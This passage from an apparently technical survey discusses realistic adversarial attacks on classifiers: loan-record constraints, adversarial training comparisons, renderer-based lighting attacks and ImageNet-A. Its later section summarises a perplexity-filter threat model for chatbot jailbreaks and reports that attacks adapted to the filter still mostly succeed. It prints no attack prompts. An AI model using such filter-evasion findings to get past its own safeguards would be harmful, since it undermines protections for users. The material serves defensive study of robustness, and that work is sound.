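A loan of $10,000 at 6% a year (r = 0.005) over 36 months has a payment of $304.22. Suppose the classifier divides the amount by $40,000, the annual rate by 30%, the term by 60 months and the payment by $1,500, so that typical values lie between 0 and 1. A norm-bounded attack may change each scaled value by at most 0.01.

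| Record | Amount | Annual rate | Term | Payment | Largest scaled change | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $10,000 | 6% | 36 months | $304.22 | 0 | Yes |
| Lower payment only | $10,000 | 6% | 36 months | $289.22 | 0.01 | No |
| Lower rate, payment recalculated | $10,000 | 5.7% | 36 months | $302.86 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Larger and longer loan | $20,000 | 6% | 60 months | $386.66 | 0.4 | Yes |

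The record with only a lower payment is within the norm bound, but no such loan exists, because a payment of $289.22 corresponds to a rate of about 2.6%. An attacker who ignores the rule and picks a payment at random within $15 of the original will match the correct figure to the cent about once in 3,000 attempts. The larger loan exceeds the bound by a factor of 40, but its figures are consistent.

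An attacker can satisfy both constraints by choosing three of the values and calculating the fourth. In the record with the lower rate, the payment falls by $1.36 as a side effect.

The formula doesn't necessarily preserve the true label. If the classifier predicts whether the borrower will repay, someone who would repay $10,000 over three years might not repay $20,000 over five. The larger loan is a possible record, but its label may differ from the seed's.

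Whether the rule constrains an attacker depends on the lender's system. If the lender's software calculates the payment, an inconsistent record can't reach the classifier. If applicants type in all four values, attackers can submit inconsistent records, and honest applicants who make typing errors will too. W then contains records that break the formula, so the formula doesn't belong among the rules that define F.

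### Training against impossible inputs

Attacks that obey a domain's rules take a lot of work to build and a lot of time to run. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found them between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower than attacks that ignore the rules. They asked whether training a classifier against the faster, unrealistic attacks would also protect it against realistic ones.

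For text, the cheap attack misspelled words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic (messages between computers that an attacker controls), the cheap attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, also follows gradients but adjusts related features together, so that the total number of bytes still equals the number of connections times the bytes per connection. For Windows malware, they compared PGD with AIMED, which alters the program file itself and tests whether it still works. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack:

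| Task | Ordinary training | Trained against the cheap attack | Trained against the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

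Training on misspellings achieved 12% to 31% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Protection against TextFooler also extended to a second synonym attack, where accuracy on tweets rose from 18.45% to 44.95%. Using four times as many misspellings brought no further gain, and neither did using 6,000 easily generated malware examples instead of 1,500.

The perfect scores for botnet traffic could be misleading, because Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only botnet traffic, and a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. The detectors' AUROC on unmodified traffic hardly changed after PGD training, which suggests that they still separated botnet traffic from other traffic as well as before. But the AUROC for Rbot was only 0.635 to begin with.

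Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the two attacks resemble each other. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than any other feature. Their perturbations also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For malware, the similarity was only 0.39.

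Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity for film reviews was 0.89, and training on the attack that took less compute still gave only partial protection there. In the malware experiment, the changes also differed in size. PGD moved the features by an average of 0.02 times the distance from a malware file to the nearest harmless one, while AIMED moved them by 42 times that distance. Because PGD's impossible changes were also much smaller than AIMED's possible ones, the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to breaking the rules.

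A further malware test used MoEvA2, which attacks a program's list of features subject to written constraints. All of its examples obeyed the constraints, compared with none of PGD's, but training on them left accuracy under AIMED at 75.75%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. Dyrmishi and colleagues call obeying such constraints necessary but not sufficient for realism, because a program with those features may not exist. MoEvA2 also changed only a small group of features, so its examples may have been too narrow to be useful even if all of them were realistic.

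These classifiers were small by current standards, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison still shows that the answer can differ completely between domains.

### The settings of a renderer

For photographs there is no simple formula like the one for loans, but there is a physical process. Light falls on objects and some of it reaches a camera. A renderer is a program that imitates this process. If s is the list of its settings, such as the lighting and the shape of an object, and R(s) is the resulting image, an attacker can solve

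maximise J(R(s + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is the norm-bounded attack applied to settings instead of pixels. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a renderer that computes the derivative of each pixel with respect to each setting. The attacker can multiply these derivatives by the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to get the gradient with respect to the settings, then follow it as PGD does.

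They described the light from all directions with 147 numbers, which can represent only smooth variations. One of their attacks changed some pixel values by 0.82, about 26 times the usual bound, but the picture still looked like an object under unusual light. When they restricted the lighting to what a standard three-parameter model of the sky can produce, successful attacks still existed but were harder to find.

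Rendering also provides the label, because the attacker knows which object is in the scene. Madan and colleagues labeled their renders this way, and the Squiggles program labels its curves similarly. But the scene's label may not fit the image. If the scene contains an orange but all the lights are off, the renderer returns a black image, which has no true label.

Every renderer simplifies how light behaves, and Liu and colleagues assumed matte surfaces, distant lamps, and light that travels from the lamp to the object to the camera without bouncing off anything else. A classifier's error on a rendered image might depend on one of these simplifications and not occur on a real photograph.

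In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested how often shapes altered to fool a classifier in one renderer still cause errors in another. They made small changes to the shapes of 3D models and fooled two ImageNet classifiers almost every time. When they rendered the same altered shapes with Mitsuba, a slower and much more realistic program, only about 60% still caused an error. The rate ranged from 32% to 83%, depending on the classifier and the intended wrong label, and the shapes rarely produced that label. Mitsuba is also a simulation, so the rate for real objects could be lower still.

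The obvious reply is to test on real photographs. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier in three ways and tested it on 500 photographs of oranges under patterns of light from a projector:

| Training data | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 renders with random lighting | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 renders with adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

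The difference between the last two rows is evidence that attacks in a simulator can reveal weaknesses that matter outside it. The test covered only oranges in a laboratory, so the gain might not carry over to other objects or to daylight.

### Learned processes and unmodified photographs

Nobody has a good renderer for many kinds of change, such as the difference between two hospitals' microscopes. A network can learn some of them from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses the term "model of natural variation" for a network that takes an input x and a setting s and returns a changed input G(x, s), perhaps the same street sign in worse weather. Training then looks for parameters θ that

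minimise the average, for (x, y) from P, of the maximum of J(G(x, s), y) over all allowed s.

Robey also studied whether a model that learned a kind of variation from one dataset can apply it to images from another. This matters because a designer may have examples of snow for some signs but not others. However, G can reproduce only the kinds of variation in its training data, and any mistakes it makes become part of the definition of a realistic change.

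*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned process to scans from the laser scanners of self-driving cars. Each pixel of a scan records a distance, and the network under attack must assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. A diffusion model generates the scan from a map of the desired classes, which also provides the true labels. In the later steps of generation, the attacker steers the scan towards one that the network labels incorrectly.

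The labels are correct only if the scan matches the map. If steering turns a car into something shaped like a bush, a network that doesn't label it a car is correct. Bouras and colleagues generate a second scan from the same map and initial noise, without steering. Errors on this scan reveal mismatches that the generator produces by itself, but not those that steering causes. Bouras and colleagues also report that attacked scans can remain statistically close to real ones, which is evidence that the scans are realistic but not that their labels are correct.

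A genuine photograph comes from a real scene and a real camera, so no model of that process is needed to establish its realism. ImageNet-A, the collection of unmodified photographs that a standard network misclassified, is based on this idea. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) examined some of the failures and found that classifiers may rely on misleading backgrounds or colours. In one case, a network confidently labelled an image "banana" but classified it correctly after the colour was changed.

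ImageNet-A contains only real photographs, so it avoids the doubts about whether images from renderers and generators could exist. But its filter selects the failures of one particular network, and a later network may handle them easily while failing on photographs that the filter discarded. The method also finds attacks only among existing photographs, which may not include, for example, an overturned bus at exactly the angle that fools a classifier. People still have to confirm what each picture shows.

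### Text and perplexity

People often break the rules of grammar, so requiring inputs to follow them would exclude much genuine text. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) instead limit how unusual an attack's word sequences can be. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Some successful jailbreaks contain gibberish that nobody would write.

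They split about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books, papers and code into adjacent pairs and counted them. The probability of a token b after a token a is roughly

p(b | a) = (number of times a and b appear together in that order) / (number of times a appears),

with 1 added to the count of every pair so that no probability is zero. The perplexity of eight tokens w₁, …, w₈ is

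( 1/p(w₂ | w₁) × 1/p(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/p(w₈ | w₇) )^(1/7).

A perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it. The attacker may submit a prompt only if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text satisfies. This limit is very permissive, since the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the perplexity would be only 32,000 if every token were equally likely to come next. It mainly excludes runs of pairs that almost never occur in the collection.

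Perplexity is a form of likelihood, but Boreiko and colleagues had practical reasons for computing it from a table of counts instead of a neural network. The same limit applies whichever chatbot is attacked, anyone can look up which pair made a prompt suspicious, and an attacker has no network to fool.

When attackers ignored the bound, it almost completely stopped two of the five attacks tested, including the strongest. It made much less difference when the attacks were adapted to it. Across ten models, the average success rate of the strongest attack fell from 89% to 82%, and the averages for the other four fell by at most 4 percentage points. The effect also varied by model. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63% against Llama2-7b but only from 97% to 96% against Llama3.1-8b. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current chatbots. Detectors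 for images showed the same difference between attackers who ignore a defence and those who adapt to it.

A stricter limit protects more but rejects more ordinary text. With a limit that accepts 95% of ordinary text, the strongest attack's success rate against Llama2-7b could barely be pushed above 25% on a smaller set of 50 requests. With a limit based on Llama2-7b's own estimate of perplexity, the success rate was 62%, the same as with the table of counts, but the attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter may look safer than it is because researchers stop the attack before it finds a solution.

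The bound can also reject perfectly fluent text. They translated 300 plainly worded requests from a standard jailbreak test and measured how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0% |

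The requests were harmful, but the filter uses only word sequences, so it would presumably reject harmless sentences in the same languages at similar rates. The text collection is officially in English. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the filter rejected more requests on average in languages with complicated word forms, although Russian is an exception. They recommend a more balanced collection and tokens that suit each language. This would help Finnish speakers, but the problem would remain for any honest writer whose text is rare, such as a chemist listing compounds or someone pasting in a serial number.

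A table of word pairs also wrongly accepts nonsense made of common pairs, such as "one of the first time in the end of the same way". Using a longer context would catch this example but require a much larger table, in which far more genuine sequences would have a count of zero.

### Possible inputs that never occur

A loan of $1.37 at 6% over 60 months, with a monthly payment of 3 cents, satisfies the loan formula, but no lender would make it. A minimum loan amount would exclude it, but a list of rules can never exclude every record that is merely odd, such as a surgeon borrowing $500 over five years to buy a lawnmower.

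Rare inputs matter for security because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random from W. If the lender's website accepts an application for $1.37, the attacker can send one. F is therefore the right set for this purpose, whatever its probability under W. But using F this way means defining what an attacker can submit and giving up the claim that everything in F is realistic. A lender who wants to know how often the classifier will fail in ordinary business still needs probabilities.

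The synonym attack in the text experiments shows a similar gap between passing a check and being realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues give "faintly executed comedy" as a realistic version of "poorly executed comedy". It passes a spelling and grammar check, as about 93% of TextFooler's successful examples did, but few reviewers would write it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also require text attacks to preserve meaning and avoid suspicion, which a spelling and grammar check doesn't test.

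Studies that appear to avoid human judgement also rely on it. MeshAdv rendered objects whose class was already known, but still asked 49 people to identify them. Participants chose the correct class in 99.3% of trials, although they had only two classes to choose from. For chatbots, a language model decided whether each jailbreak had succeeded. It agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 responses, but missed 18% of the successes people had identified.

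Defenders of rules can answer that only some of these tasks require people. Pierazzi and colleagues' plausibility condition concerns whether an object would look right to a person who inspects it. If nobody inspects the programs that reach a malware detector, a designer can drop this condition and check the other three by machine. If an analyst does inspect them, the analyst is part of the system under attack, and the threat model should include a measurement of what analysts notice. Whether people are needed to check labels depends on the domain. A sandbox can confirm that a program is still malicious without human judgement, but no comparable test exists for whether an altered film review is still favourable.
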